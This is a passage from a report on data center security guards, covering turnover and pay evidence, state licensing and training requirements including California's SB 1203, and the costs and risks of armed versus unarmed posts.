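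New guards are much more likely to leave in their first month than in their second, so the chance of leaving is not constant. TEAM Software's figures show that 18 percent are gone by day 30 and 26.4 percent by day 60, which means that about 10 percent of those who stay through the first month leave in the second. ASIS International's *Contract Security Workforce Metrics* (2026), a webinar summary, also reports that companies lose nearly one in five new guards within 30 days, but the speaker was TEAM Software's former president, so this is probably the same data.

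Early quitting changes the table only slightly. At 100 percent turnover, the share of guards with under 90 days of tenure would fall from 22 to roughly 20 percent. The larger effect is on how long the other guards have been there. When most departures happen early, a few positions turn over repeatedly while the remaining guards stay for years. A site might have a stable weekday crew but keep losing guards from its weekend night shift.

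Transfers between sites raise the share of guards who are new to their site. If a company loses 50 percent of its guards in a year and transfers none, 12 percent have been at their current site for under 90 days. If it moves another 20 percent to different sites, the share rises to 16 percent.

A rough check comes from a union survey in Philadelphia, which drew 552 responses from guards at Allied Universal, GardaWorld, Securitas and other companies. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that a third of members had been in their positions for six months or less. If guards are equally likely to leave however long they have been in a position, that implies annual turnover of about 81 percent. "Position" may mean a site as well as an employer, and the guards who answered may not be typical.

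### What a new guard does not know

A guard can learn the post orders in a day or two, but getting to know the site takes longer. Shield of Steel's *Guard Turnover*, a guard company's blog post, points out that an officer in the first week does not recognize the regular visitors, know the quirks of the access system or know which tenant has a restraining order against someone. A new guard at a colocation site has more faces to learn because the site has dozens of customers. An impostor who claims to be a regular visitor is more likely to get past a new guard.

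Guards also need time to learn a site's alarms. Nuisance alarms have harmless causes, such as wind, an animal or a door that does not latch properly. A guard who has worked at a building for a year knows which door fails to latch, and may also notice when it sets off an alarm at an hour when nobody should be using the door. A new guard has to investigate each alarm from scratch, or copies colleagues who have stopped investigating.

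Training is also lost when guards leave. Brian Howell, head of security at the food company ADM, told Security Magazine that guard companies are "in a constant train and re-train situation" and that he would like to bring key guard positions in-house. Each departure also means one more former guard who knows a site's codes and routines.

Direct evidence that newer staff perform worse is thin. *Labor standards and airport safety and security*, a policy brief, cites a finding that newer airport workers were 80 percent more likely than experienced ones to receive citations for security violations. These citations show that workers broke rules, which is different from missing an intruder. Familiarity also has risks, since a guard who has known a contractor for years may still let him in the week after the contractor loses his job.

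### Pay and turnover among airport screeners

The best evidence on whether higher pay keeps guards in their jobs comes from airport screeners. Like data center guards, they worked for outside companies, earned low wages and spent long shifts watching for rare threats.

GAO reported that screener turnover at 19 large airports averaged 126 percent from May 1998 through April 1999, based on rates the airports had reported to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Rates ranged from 37 percent in Honolulu to 416 percent in St. Louis, and five airports had rates of 200 percent or more. At one airport the auditors visited, companies had trained 993 screeners over about a year but still employed only 142 of them at the end.

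Some companies paid new screeners the federal minimum wage of $5.15 an hour. At one airport, screeners started at $6.25 while a fast-food restaurant in the same building paid $7. The FAA and the aviation industry both blamed the turnover on low wages, minimal benefits and daily stress, but the audit did not test that explanation.

A wage increase at San Francisco's airport came closer to a test of how pay affects turnover. In 2000 the airport introduced a minimum wage of $10 an hour with full benefits, or $11.25 without, for workers in secure areas. For *Living Wages and Economic Performance*, Reich, Hall and Jacobs (2003) surveyed airport employers and workers in the summer and fall of 2001 and compared turnover in April 2000 and June 2001.

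| Job | Entry pay before | Entry pay after | Turnover before | Turnover after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security screener | $5.90 | $10.00 | 94.7 percent | 18.7 percent |
| Cabin cleaner | $7.70 | $10.20 | 16.3 percent | 9.2 percent |
| Baggage and ramp worker | $8.20 | $10.45 | 36.9 percent | 27.8 percent |
| Customer service agent | $8.30 | $10.50 | 36.2 percent | 34.6 percent |

Screeners got by far the largest raise, and their turnover fell by far the most. To check the employers' answers, the researchers used the airport's security badge records to estimate how often companies had to replace workers. The estimates also suggested that turnover fell, with the drop concentrated among screeners and wheelchair attendants. The records cover only people who still worked at the airport in June 2001, so the researchers had to infer past departures from how long current staff had been there.

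Besides raising pay, the program increased screener training from a few hours to 40 and added health benefits and paid leave. About 2,400 airport workers gained union representation after the new policies took effect. The Bay Area economy was also weakening by the end of the period, so workers had fewer other jobs to move to. One contractor's experience suggests that the economy was not the main reason workers stayed. It had over ten times as many employees in San Francisco as at a nearby airport where wages had stayed low, yet its recruiters spent 75 percent of their time finding workers for the low-wage airport.

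The study is strong evidence that a large improvement in pay and conditions can cut turnover sharply, but it cannot show how much of the fall came from wages alone. Baggage workers and customer service agents got similar raises, yet turnover fell by a quarter in one group and hardly at all in the other.

### Whether a raise pays for itself

In San Francisco, savings on recruiting and training covered only a small part of the cost of higher pay, although advocates often argue that they will cover all of it. Reich and colleagues estimated that replacing a worker cost $4,275 and that lower turnover saved employers $6.6 million a year. The program's direct cost was $42.7 million a year.

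By the same arithmetic, a raise at a data center probably would not pay for itself through lower turnover. An extra dollar an hour adds $8,760 a year to the wages for one round-the-clock post. If replacing a guard costs about $8,000, roughly the San Francisco figure adjusted for inflation, the raise would have to prevent 1.1 departures a year among the 4.2 guards who cover the post, a 26-percentage-point drop in turnover. Turnover among the San Francisco screeners fell by about 21 points for each dollar of their average raise, when a dollar was worth nearly twice as much.

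Other estimates of the cost of replacing a guard would make a raise easier to justify. A US Department of Labor estimate that ASIS International cites puts the cost at 25 to 33 percent of annual salary, or about $11,000 to $15,000 for a guard on $22 an hour. But most clients would probably have to justify a raise by better security rather than savings on hiring.

### Pay, turnover and detection

The evidence that lower turnover improves detection is much weaker than the evidence that better pay lowers turnover. Reich and colleagues compared FAA counts of security breaches detected in 1998 and 1999 with screener turnover at 16 large airports. Their regression, which also takes account of passenger numbers, is

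breaches detected = 134.81 − 0.615 × turnover rate + 0.005 × thousands of passengers.

An airport with turnover 100 points higher would detect about 62 fewer breaches, other things being equal. Turnover and passenger numbers together explain 39 percent of the variation between airports, and the turnover result is significant only at the 90 percent level.

The researchers called the results suggestive. They had to assume that people tried to bring forbidden items through at the same rate everywhere. The FAA counts also mix breaches at checkpoints with breaches elsewhere in the airport.

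Another problem is that passenger numbers include people changing planes, whom screeners at that airport may never have checked. This seems more likely to make hub airports look worse than they were, since they screen fewer people than their passenger totals, though the researchers thought it would make them look better. Atlanta and St. Louis, the two airports with the highest turnover, were both hubs, so the passenger counts may explain some of the apparent effect of turnover.

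GAO also found that screener turnover was about 50 percent or less in Belgium, Canada, France, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom. In a joint test, screeners from one of these countries found test objects at more than twice the rate of American screeners. Most of the five countries paid screeners more, most trained them longer, and in all five the government or the airport ran screening instead of the airlines. GAO could not tell which of these differences mattered.

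### Supervisors, sites and other reasons to leave

Many people in the industry say that management matters as much as pay. ASIS International cites a large Gallup study of workers in general, in which conflict with supervisors was the top reason for quitting, ahead of low pay. Security Magazine reviewed other studies and ranked unsatisfactory pay first, with poor supervision and lack of recognition among the other causes, so the two articles don't establish which matters more for guards.

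Michael Goodboe, who ran training at the guard company Wackenhut, argued in ASIS International's 2002 article that supervisors drive guards away with a "my way or the highway" approach. He described one supervisor who kept returning an officer's reports as badly written without explaining how to improve them. A later supervisor coached the officer, who became a skilled report writer. Goodboe said Wackenhut's supervisor training had substantially reduced turnover, but he gave no figures and was describing his own program.

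The client controls some of the causes of turnover. Carrabba told Security Management that even where pay is comparable, the site's environment and the respect guards receive decide whether they stay. Guards work in the client's building, so the security company may be unable to fix a freezing gatehouse or a rude facilities manager. The same article shows that small differences in pay also matter. One of Carrabba's colleagues complained of "job hoppers", and many guards change companies for very small raises, so a guard who needs rent money may leave a site they like for an extra 50 cents.

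Companies mostly try to keep guards in ways other than general raises. In the Trackforce survey that ASIS reported, more than 40 percent of security companies named turnover as their top challenge. Sixty percent offered chances for promotion, 56 percent offered incentives such as referral and stay bonuses, and 52 percent offered learning and certification programs. Twenty-three percent had no formal retention process.

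Little good evidence shows which of these measures work. AviationPros' *Bonuses Don't Cut Turnover for TSA* reported disappointing results from bonuses for federal airport screeners, and the director of Las Vegas' airport said he had seen no reduction in turnover. TEAM Software found retention 16 percent higher among employees who used a service that pays wages as they earn them, but people who sign up may already be planning to stay.

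Since so many guards leave in the first month, measures taken before or soon after hiring look more promising. ASIS International recommends realistic job previews, which tell applicants about the boredom, the night shifts and the cold before they accept. Some unsuitable applicants then drop out before the company has paid to train them. ASIS also suggests timing bonuses to keep new guards past the months when most leave.

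Promotion is limited because the industry has far more guards than supervisory jobs. Large data centers may offer more chances for promotion than most sites. A guard on a hyperscale campus can move up several ranks without leaving the site, while a guard who works alone in an office lobby usually has to leave the site to get promoted.

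## State licences and required training hours

In most states, a security company that loses half its guards in a year must replace them with guards who are licensed or registered. The usual conditions, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, are a minimum age of 18, a background check and some training. States that do not license unarmed guards leave more of these decisions to employers and clients. If a company builds a very large AI campus in such a state, its contract with the security company might contain the only training rules that apply to the site's unarmed guards.

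### Company licences, guard registrations and firearm permits

A company licence lets a business sell guard services. The Texas Occupations Code's *Security Services Contractor License Required; Scope of License* prohibits anyone from acting as a guard company, or offering the service, without a security services contractor licence. California's equivalent is the private patrol operator licence. The California Senate Committee on Public Safety's *SB 1203* (2026), an April analysis of a bill on guard training, counts 2,978 of these operators and 331,437 registered guards, or about 111 guards per company. The guard total probably includes people who are still registered but no longer work as guards.

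A guard registration lets one person work as a guard. Texas calls it an individual licence and also requires the guard to work for a licensed company (Texas Occupations Code, *Individual License Required*). Virginia has a similar condition (Virginia Administrative Code, *Regulations Relating to Private Security Services Registered Personnel*). A Virginia registration lasts up to two years and costs $25, plus $50 for fingerprint processing. It shows that the holder is an adult who is legally allowed to live in the United States, had no record that led the state to refuse them, and finished a short course, but not that they can run a camera room or spot a forged badge.

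Virginia registers security workers by type of work, which determines how many hours of training they need. An unarmed guard needs 18 hours, the same as a locksmith. A dispatcher at an alarm-monitoring center needs 8, a private investigator 60, and the handler of a dog that detects explosives or drugs 160. A data center under construction may use both unarmed guards and dog handlers.

Registration also brings legal duties. A Virginia guard may not pass on information learned on the job without the client's written consent, except to the police, the courts and the regulator. An operator at an alarm-monitoring center must try to phone the site before sending police to a burglar alarm, and try one other contact if nobody answers. Those calls make it take longer to confirm an alarm, but a client can avoid the delay by authorizing immediate dispatch in writing.

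A firearm permit is separate from the registration and does not replace it. Virginia requires a permit, called a firearms endorsement, for any guard who carries a gun or has access to one on duty. The endorsement lasts up to 12 months and covers only the types of gun on which the guard has qualified. California applicants must complete firearms training and pass an assessment of their judgment and self-control. They must also pass a shooting test and a written exam every two years to keep the permit. The Texas Department of Public Safety, which licenses guards, says in its *Private Security News* that armed guards must learn self-defense tactics and take the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, a long psychological questionnaire.

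California regulates in-house guards under a different law from contract guards, with lower standards. In-house guards need 24 hours of training, compared with 40 for contract guards, and are not allowed to carry guns, batons or pepper spray. They need to register only if they wear a distinctive uniform and deal with the public, so a camera operator in ordinary clothes might not have to. The state had 9,180 registered in-house officers, one for every 36 registered contract guards. A California data center that hired its own guards to get better ones would start from a lower legal minimum.

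### Background checks and starting work

Virginia guards must submit fingerprints on or before their first day of work. The Virginia State Police then search state and national criminal records. The state may refuse anyone with a felony conviction, or with a conviction for certain lesser offenses such as assault, property damage, and drug or firearm crimes. A plea of no contest counts as a conviction. The state may also refuse anyone who has had trouble with a security licence in another state or made a false statement on the application. Because refusal is discretionary, a person with an old conviction can still become a guard.

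Virginia does not repeat the whole background check when a guard renews, and it requires new fingerprints only from armored car staff. Other guards have to report any new conviction themselves, to the state and their employer, within 10 days. A guard who doesn't report one could keep working until someone else finds out.

Many guards can start work before they complete the state's licensing process. In Virginia, an unarmed guard may work for 90 consecutive days while completing the required training, according to the Department of Criminal Justice Services (DCJS) page *Unarmed Security Officer/Courier*. The employer must have the guard's fingerprints submitted and give the guard an authorization form to carry with photo identification. A guard who failed to finish the training on time for a previous employer does not get this grace period. The state can also issue a temporary registration,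 valid for up to 120 days, while it waits for the fingerprint results.

In Texas, an unarmed applicant who has submitted fingerprints and a substantially complete application can begin work after 48 hours, even if the state has not responded, according to Texas DPS's *Working Prior to Licensure* (2020). The employer must first search the state's criminal history and sex offender databases and keep a record of the search. A state database may well miss convictions elsewhere, so the fingerprint check could later reveal one that the employer's search missed. *Tex. Occ. Code Section 1702.230* contains the same 48-hour rule and excludes armed guards from it.

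In California, a security company must confirm that a person holds a valid registration before letting them work as a guard, according to CalMatters (2025), a news site that tracks the state's bills. The guard can still start work with most of the required training unfinished.

These checks help exclude people with criminal records, but they are much less useful against an applicant with no record who takes the job to steal, or a guard who later accepts a bribe. Data center guards handle keys, badges and visitor lists, so a client with valuable equipment has reason to ask for more than the state does, such as confirmation of past employment.

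### Required hours in Virginia, Texas and California

The table below compares the rules in three states with many data centers. It separates California's current requirements from those that begin in January 2029.

| State | Registers unarmed guards | Hours for unarmed guards | Added hours for armed guards | Timing for unarmed guards | Refresher for unarmed guards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia | Yes | 18 | 32 | May work up to 90 days before finishing | 4 hours every two years |
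| Texas | Yes | 6 in one approved course | 45 (in 2020) | May start work 48 hours after applying | None |
| California, now | Yes | 40 | 8 or more | 8 hours before registration, 16 within 30 days after it, the other 16 within six months | 8 hours a year |
| California, from 2029 | Yes | 50 | 8 or more | 8 hours before registration, 18 within 30 days after it, the other 24 within six months | 12 hours a year |

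Texas DPS's *Training and Continuing Education* (2020) requires every guard to take the Level II course but gives no minimum length. TEEX, a training agency in the Texas A&M University System, sells a six-hour online version for $60, described in its *Private Security Level II*. Guard companies can also teach the course to their own recruits. Armed guards also take the 45-hour Level III course. The state's *Continuing Education Requirements by Individual Private Security License Type* exempts unarmed guards from refresher training and requires six hours every two years for armed guards.

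A Texas guard can meet the state's training requirement in less than one shift, while a California guard needs a full working week. After the first year, California's eight hours of annual training take up about 0.4 percent of a full-time guard's working time. Virginia's four hours every two years take up 0.1 percent.

Many states recommend about 8 hours of training before a guard's first assignment and another 8 to 16 on the job, for a total of 16 to 24, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Virginia's 18 hours fall within that range and California's 40 are well above it. The Texas course is six hours, less than the 8 recommended before a first assignment.

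High turnover weakens these requirements because guards can work for weeks or months before they have to finish training. At annual turnover of 50 to 90 percent, the range estimated earlier for contract guards, 12 to 20 percent of guards would have been in their jobs for less than 90 days. In Virginia, all of them could legally be working with their training unfinished. California allows six months to finish training, and about 22 to 36 percent of guards would have been in their jobs for less time than that. The actual share with unfinished training should be lower, because guards who change companies often bring their certificates with them. But companies have a reason to delay the later hours of training until near the deadline, since many new guards will have quit by then.

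Virginia offers partial training exemptions to former police officers with five continuous years of service and to people who have worked five years in the same type of security job. Some of the best-qualified applicants for jobs like the Sterling dispatch post, which required police or similar experience, may therefore have taken the fewest hours of guard training.

### What the courses teach

Everyone registering as a guard in California must first take a course on making arrests and using force. Virginia requires its eight-hour course on arrest powers only for armed guards. It defines an unarmed guard as someone who observes, detects and reports, which is much closer to what data centers hire guards to do than making arrests or using force.

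The California course lasts about eight hours and covers 24 topics, an average of 20 minutes each, according to the California Senate Committee on Business, Professions and Economic Development's *SB 1203* (2026). The topics include citizen's arrest, limits on searches, trespass law, legal liability, medical emergencies and active shooters. Much of the course covers when force is lawful, when a guard must step in to stop a colleague from using too much, and how to calm people down. Terrorism awareness can only be an elective in California, whereas Virginia requires training on the signs of terrorism.

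California allows half of its use-of-force training for security guards to be done remotely, but some online schools did not want to provide the classroom half. A 2025 law now requires a single provider to teach and certify the whole course within six months before registration (Office of Senator Laura Richardson, *Governor Newsom Swiftly Signs Senator Richardson's Security Training Bill into Law*, 2025).

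Security companies are allowed to teach their own applicants and employees. This is convenient, but a company with an empty post to fill has an interest in passing people quickly. California's regulator, the Bureau of Security and Investigative Services, can observe the arrest course test without notice, which should help if it does so often enough.

The arrest course leaves out most of a data center guard's ordinary work. Its required topics do not include checking identity documents, operating an access control system, judging whether an alarm is real, or watching cameras for hours without losing concentration. They also omit spotting someone who follows an employee through a door or takes out a stolen disk drive. Trespass law and emergency response are relevant, but a guard at a loading dock also needs to know what paperwork should accompany a server leaving the building.

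The bureau sets the content of the additional 32 hours of skills training by regulation, so those hours can fill some of these gaps. Virginia's 18 hours include patrol, access control, communications, report writing and emergency procedures, all of which a data center guard would use. None of Virginia's subject headings is specific to data centers, which is unsurprising, since the same course has to serve guards at shops, hospitals and apartment buildings.

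### Senate Bill 1203

On September 30, 2026, California's governor signed Senate Bill 1203, which increases training for both contract and in-house guards. Most of its provisions take effect on January 1, 2029. The SEIU's California branch sponsored the bill, formally called the Stand for Security: Security Industry Standards and Public Safety Act. "Stand for Security" is also the name of the union's campaign for guards. The Assembly passed the bill 58 to 19, and the Senate approved the final version 29 to 10.

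SB 1203 raises skills training from 32 hours to 42, in addition to the eight-hour arrest course. A new guard will need about 50 hours in total, compared with about 40 now. The law's text, reprinted in GovBuddy's *SB 1203* (2026), puts the arrest course in its own subsection and requires applicants to complete it before they apply. The 42 hours are in a separate subsection, and guards must complete them within six months of registration. The machine-written summary in CalMatters' *SB 1203* (2026) wrongly counts the arrest course as part of the 42 hours.

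The ten extra hours match two new requirements. Guards must spend eight hours practicing de-escalation (calming a tense person or situation before it turns violent) through role-play with an in-person instructor. They must also spend two hours learning their rights as workers, and a union representing them can ask to teach that part. None of the added hours are specifically for access control, alarms or cameras, though the bureau could still add such subjects when it revises the curriculum.

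Only part of the 42 hours of training has to be in person, although news reports and summaries often describe all of it that way. The law requires "traditional classroom instruction," which it defines as having the instructor physically present for at least half of the course. If the rule applies to the 42 hours as a whole, guards could take up to 21 of them remotely.

Annual refresher training rises from eight to 12 hours, including at least four on de-escalation. Companies will have to pay for the initial skills course, for the time that employees and people with job offers spend taking it, and for the time guards spend on refresher training. Guards may not do the initial skills training while on duty at a post. The regulator's maximum administrative fine for companies and guards rises from $2,500 to $10,000 per violation.

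Required training will increase more for in-house guards, from 24 hours to about 50, because the same 42 hours and arrest course will apply to them. This will remove the present gap in required hours between in-house and contract guards.

A second bill, Senate Bill 1148, became law on the same day (LegiScan, *CA SB1148*, 2026). According to CalMatters, it lets people who have completed the arrest course take their skills training before the state issues a registration. A company could then fully train guards before their first day at a data center. Companies are not required to do this, and those that do risk paying to train recruits who never turn up.

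### The union's case and the industry's objections

SEIU California told the California Senate Committee on Public Safety that guards face dangerous situations without enough preparation. It said guards restrain trespassers, detain suspects and deal with behavioral health crises, and do so more often because police forces are short of staff. Its most specific complaint was that existing courses describe de-escalation without making guards practice it. This objection is reasonable, since the training averages 20 minutes per topic.

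Senator Lola Smallwood-Cuevas, who wrote SB 1203, said in a statement from her office, *Senator Smallwood-Cuevas Releases Statement on Senate Passage of SB 1203*, that California's 330,000 licensed guards outnumber its police officers by nearly four to one and often face emergencies alone. She was once an organizer for an SEIU affiliate that unionized guards, according to Sabalow (2026), *Democrats' plan to raise pay for security guards would pressure employers into labor deals*. Industry representatives told Sabalow that about 20 percent of private guards belonged to unions, so the early version of the bill could have brought the union many new members.

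That version would have barred security companies from teaching the arrest course unless they had a union contract with wages at least 30 percent above the state minimum. It would also have had a state commission set minimum pay for guards. Allied Universal and the trade association CALSAGA opposed it, saying that there were too few outside trainers, that hiring would stall, and that clients would replace guards with technology or with unlicensed workers given titles such as "Event Staff."

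CALSAGA's *NO on SB 1203* put the cost at more than $2 billion a year, of which $350 million was for training. Allied Universal put the training cost at over $534 million. Its calculation for initial training assumed 360,000 guards, 50 hours each, pay of $20 an hour and 15 percent for payroll taxes:

360,000 × 50 × $20 × 1.15 = $414 million.

Allied Universal calculated about $207 million, exactly half the correct result. The estimate is also a poor measure of the bill's effect, because it assumes every guard in the state is a new recruit and includes 40 hours of training that the state already required. The company's $198.7 million estimate for refresher training is arithmetically correct, but it also includes eight hours a year that guards already had to complete.

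The legislature later removed the union-contract condition and the wage commission, and cut the proposed refresher from 16 hours to 12. Security companies can still train their own guards. The legislature kept the total of about 50 hours for a new guard by moving the extra de-escalation practice from the arrest course to the skills training.

A rough estimate for the final law comes out much lower than the industry's figures. Suppose that one guard in eight is new to the occupation each year, as federal projections of job openings imply, and keep Allied Universal's other assumptions, including overtime pay of $30 an hour for refreshers. The added hours would then cost

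- 45,000 new guards × 10 hours × $23 = $10 million for initial training
- 360,000 guards × 4 hours × $34.50 = $50 million for refreshers.

That is about $60 million a year in wages and payroll taxes. If companies currently pay guards for none of their skills or refresher training, they will have to start paying for all of it, at a cost of about $193 million. Both figures leave out instructors and classrooms. They would also be too low if many more people register each year than federal projections suggest, which is likely because so many guards quit within weeks.

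The effect on a data center is small. The four extra refresher hours would cost about $580 a year for the 4.2 guards who staff a round-the-clock post, and the ten extra initial hours would cost $230 for each newly registered guard. By the earlier estimate, a post whose guards earn $22 an hour costs the client roughly $306,000 a year. A data center seems unlikely to cut a post over such a small increase, though a shop that employs one guard on a thin margin might consider it. CALSAGA based its prediction of job losses partly on a comparison with California's minimum wage for fast-food workers. That comparison became much weaker when the legislature dropped the wage commission.

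The legislature's staff raised more persuasive objections. The California Senate Committee on Business, Professions and Economic Development pointed out that the state had overhauled its guard training in December 2023 and had not yet evaluated the results. The bureau had proposed more training in 2024, but the committee chose to wait until 2028 to revisit the subject. Senator Caroline Menjivar, who had worked as a guard for five years, also told colleagues that parts of the April version duplicated existing rules or would override a recent law.

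The state will also have costs. The bureau expected to spend millions of dollars on its new duties under an earlier version of the bill, according to a fiscal analysis for the California Legislature. Security companies and guards may end up covering some of this, because their fees fund the bureau.

### Training at the site

State courses have to suit guards everywhere, so the employer and client have to teach what is specific to each building. For this reason, the same committee's staff thought proposed lessons for streets, homes and government property should be taught at the individual job site. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reports that most guards learn their job in a few weeks and that employers usually teach emergency procedures, crime prevention and communication.

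A new guard at a data center has to learn the post orders, the access system, the approval process for visitors and the procedure for moving equipment. The guard also has to know which alarms require an immediate call to the police and which to the facility's engineers. Guards learn much of this best by working alongside someone who knows the site. A guard who moves to another client keeps the state certificate but usually has to start the site training again.

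Security companies and data center operators publish little about how many hours they spend training guards. They seem to rely partly on prior experience instead. Allied Universal, for example, asks for two years' experience in its job notices for Atlanta and Ashburn. Experience elsewhere helps with the general parts of the job but not with the layout and routines of a new building.

Site training would not be expensive, and a client can require it in its contract. A 40-hour week of training for a new guard at $22 an hour costs $880 in wages. With annual turnover of 50 to 90 percent, a round-the-clock post would need two to four new guards a year. Including the security company's usual markup, the client would pay around $2,900 to $5,300 a year, or between 1 and 2 percent of the cost of the post. A trainer's time would add to that. The security company has less reason to offer the extra week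 on its own, because a rival that leaves it out can quote a lower price.

California law requires most employers to have a plan for preventing workplace violence, which also gives them a legal reason to review what their security contractor teaches. Ogletree, an employment law firm, suggests that clients check how the contractor's training and incident procedures fit into that plan. This advice concerns violence rather than theft or intrusion, but a client could review the rest of the guards' training at the same time.

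### Whether more hours make better guards

Almost no direct evidence shows how many hours of training a guard needs. Neither side in the California dispute gave the Senate committees a comparison of guards with more and less training. The California Federation of Labor Unions, which supported the bill, said that guards report feeling unprepared. CALSAGA correctly said that doubling the arrest course had no demonstrated benefit, but the longer course has not been tested and may still work.

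The airport evidence described earlier does not isolate the effect of training, because pay and other conditions differed too. Screeners also practice one narrow task many times a day. A data center guard may go years without seeing a real intruder, and is likely to forget classroom training unless it is repeated.

The content of the training probably matters more than the number of hours. Eight hours of role-play with angry strangers should make a guard better at handling them, which is useful in a hospital emergency room and occasionally at a data center's front desk. It is unlikely to help the guard notice a forged work order. For most data center posts, the same money would be better spent on a day of on-site training about false identities, unusual alarms and equipment removal.

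Companies in California already report physical altercations and shootings to the state. Starting in 2029, they will also have to report whether the guard involved had completed all required training, and the bureau will publish annual figures from these reports. If 30 percent of the guards in reported altercations had not finished their training, that would not necessarily mean that poor training caused the altercations. It could simply reflect how many guards are new, since between 22 and 36 percent of all guards may be in their first six months on the job. The reports will also not include intruders whom a guard failed to notice, which is the kind of failure that matters most at a data center.

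## Armed and unarmed guards

An armed guard carries a gun on duty. A guard who carries a baton, pepper spray or a stun device but no gun counts as unarmed.

Job notices do not always make clear whether a guard will be armed. Switch, a Nevada data center operator, says in its *Critical Infrastructure Security Officer* notice that applicants must be legally able to carry "firearms or less-lethal tools where applicable," which could describe either kind of post. Iron Mountain's *Armed Officer, Safety & Security (7pm-7am)* is clearer, requiring armed officers in Manassas, Virginia, to keep up their training with firearms, batons and handcuffs.

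An operator that hires an off-duty police officer for a weekend of protests has an armed person at the gate even if all its guards are unarmed. Because the officer has police training, experience with off-duty officers is a poor guide to what would happen if the operator armed its contract guards.

### How many data center guards carry guns

Most contract guards at commercial data centers are unarmed. The most direct evidence is *Physical security* (Heslin and Lawrence, 2019), a report for the Uptime Institute, which certifies and studies data centers. It reported that guards were armed at some data centers but unarmed at most, especially outside the United States. The report drew on a 2017 member survey and interviews with seven operators. One operator, a North American financial company, had armed guards at some of its sites, and three others said theirs were unarmed. In the survey, 94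 percent of respondents had guards around the clock, but the report gave no percentage for armed guards.

Recent job advertisements are consistent with this. The Atlanta and Mesa notices described earlier are both for unarmed guards. Salute's advertisements for a *Data Center Security Officer*, for work with hyperscale clients, and a *Data Center Construction Security Officer* also specify unarmed patrols.

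Armed posts seem to cluster at sites that do government work and at operators that employ their own guards. Patriot Group International's *Cleared Armed Security Officer* (2026) advertises contract work at data centers in Springfield or Culpeper, Virginia, for guards with a Secret clearance. A second notice from the company for the same two places requires a top-level clearance and a polygraph test. Iron Mountain, which rents space to many customers, hires its armed officers directly. According to its *Armed Lead Officer, Safety & Security (Day Shift)*, customer contracts require US citizenship, which suggests that some customers are government agencies or their suppliers.

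Switch tells applicants that its security job is "not a traditional contract security position." Some years ago, ITPro's *Inside the data centre that powers Las Vegas casinos* reported that Switch's guards, mostly former US Marines, patrolled on foot and in Humvees with assault rifles. Data center guards more usually work at a lobby desk, and Switch's may no longer patrol this way.

In Trackforce's pay survey (2025), 40 percent of guard companies said they employed no armed guards. A company with 1,000 guards counts as an employer of armed guards even if only two of them carry guns, so the share of guards who are armed could be far below 60 percent. The survey covered only slightly more than 300 security professionals worldwide, and some of them ran in-house teams rather than guard companies.

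It is fairly safe to conclude that most contract guards at US data centers are unarmed. The armed share seems likely to be below 20 percent, but any percentage is a guess because nobody appears to have published a count. A decision by one very large client could change the figure.

### What an armed post costs

The same survey gives the best available comparison of pay. ASIS reports these answers for armed guards:

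| Hourly pay for armed guards | Share of companies |
|---|---|
| $13.00 to $18.00 | 3 percent |
| $18.25 to $24.00 | 23 percent |
| $24.25 to $30.00 | 15 percent |
| More than $30.00 | 17 percent |
| Company employs none | 40 percent |

About 55 percent of companies that employ armed guards pay them more than $24 an hour, while only about 10 percent of companies with unarmed guards pay those guards more than $25. Based on interpolation within the pay bands, the median company pays roughly $19 an hour for unarmed guards and $25 for armed ones.

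An extra $6 an hour adds about $53,000 a year to the wages for a round-the-clock post. At the industry's average markup, the client would pay about $84,000 more, which would raise the cost of a post with guards on $22 an hour from $306,000 to about $390,000.

Part of the $6 difference may reflect the guards' experience, since armed posts often go to people with police or military backgrounds, who could ask for more money anyway. The survey covers only wages, so it leaves out what the security company spends on weapons, ammunition, range practice, permit training and safe gun storage.

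The largest unknown is the extra insurance premium for armed guards. Insurers have good reason to charge more for a guard who might shoot someone, but figures for data centers are hard to find.

### Why most operators choose unarmed guards

Few of the incidents that operators report require a gun. In a 2017 Uptime Institute survey, about 50 members reported ten attempts to get onto their data center sites and two successful intrusions over the previous five years, plus four attempted and two successful breaches of infrastructure outside the facility. Operators interviewed in 2019 mostly described policy violations. The outsiders they described included locals who climbed a fence to take a shortcut, lost drivers asking for directions, and people who mistook a healthcare company's data center for a hospital.

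Heslin and Lawrence also reported that the institute had collected incident reports for nearly 20 years without recording an outage caused by malicious action. Mission Critical's *Physical security outside of the data center inside the white space* counts five reported cases of sabotage or equipment theft at data centers between 2006 and 2016. These numbers are old and probably too low, because operators have little reason to publicize a break-in. Even if the true number were several times higher, armed attacks would still be very rare.

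A gun is also useless against many of the people who do get in. Equinix's *3 Ways High-Performance Data Centers Mitigate Risk* (2025) says impostors who talk their way past security are often the biggest threat. TRG Datacenters' *Understanding Data Center Security* says a determined attacker can bypass armed guards by renting space in the building. Both companies are advertising their own services, but the reasoning is sound. An armed guard who believes a forged work order will let the visitor in, just as an unarmed guard would.

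In most states, armed guards, like other people, may use deadly force only against an imminent threat of death or serious injury, and not simply to protect property.

The operator must weigh these rare benefits against a risk that is present all year. A round-the-clock armed post puts a loaded gun near staff and visitors for 8,760 hours a year. With three shifts a day, guards store it, hand it over or put it on more than 1,000 times. Iron Mountain requires company weapons to stay on its property unless managers authorize training elsewhere. That should prevent thefts from guards' cars and homes, but the site must then store guns, and a dishonest employee might steal one. Patriot Group International's guards even help maintain the armory.

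No one knows how often data center guards accidentally shoot someone or lose a weapon, so the size of this risk is a matter of judgment. High turnover increases it. If 12 to 20 percent of guards have been in the job for less than 90 days, arming every post would give guns to many people whose supervisors barely know them. Better pay for armed guards might reduce the share of new guards.

Clients worry about liability as much as security companies do. Guards work in the client's building under post orders that the client approved, so if a guard shoots a harmless trespasser, the trespasser's lawyers will probably sue both the client and the security company. A large settlement could exceed the $1.5 million a year that five round-the-clock posts cost.

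Operators also consider how guards look to customers, which can favor either armed or unarmed guards. Some visitors dislike being met by an armed guard, while others find it reassuring. Heslin and Lawrence noted that extreme security measures sometimes serve a marketing purpose. Iron Mountain evidently sees no conflict between carrying a gun and good customer service, since it wants its armed officers to act as a "brand ambassador" too.

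### The case for arming, and what changed in 2026

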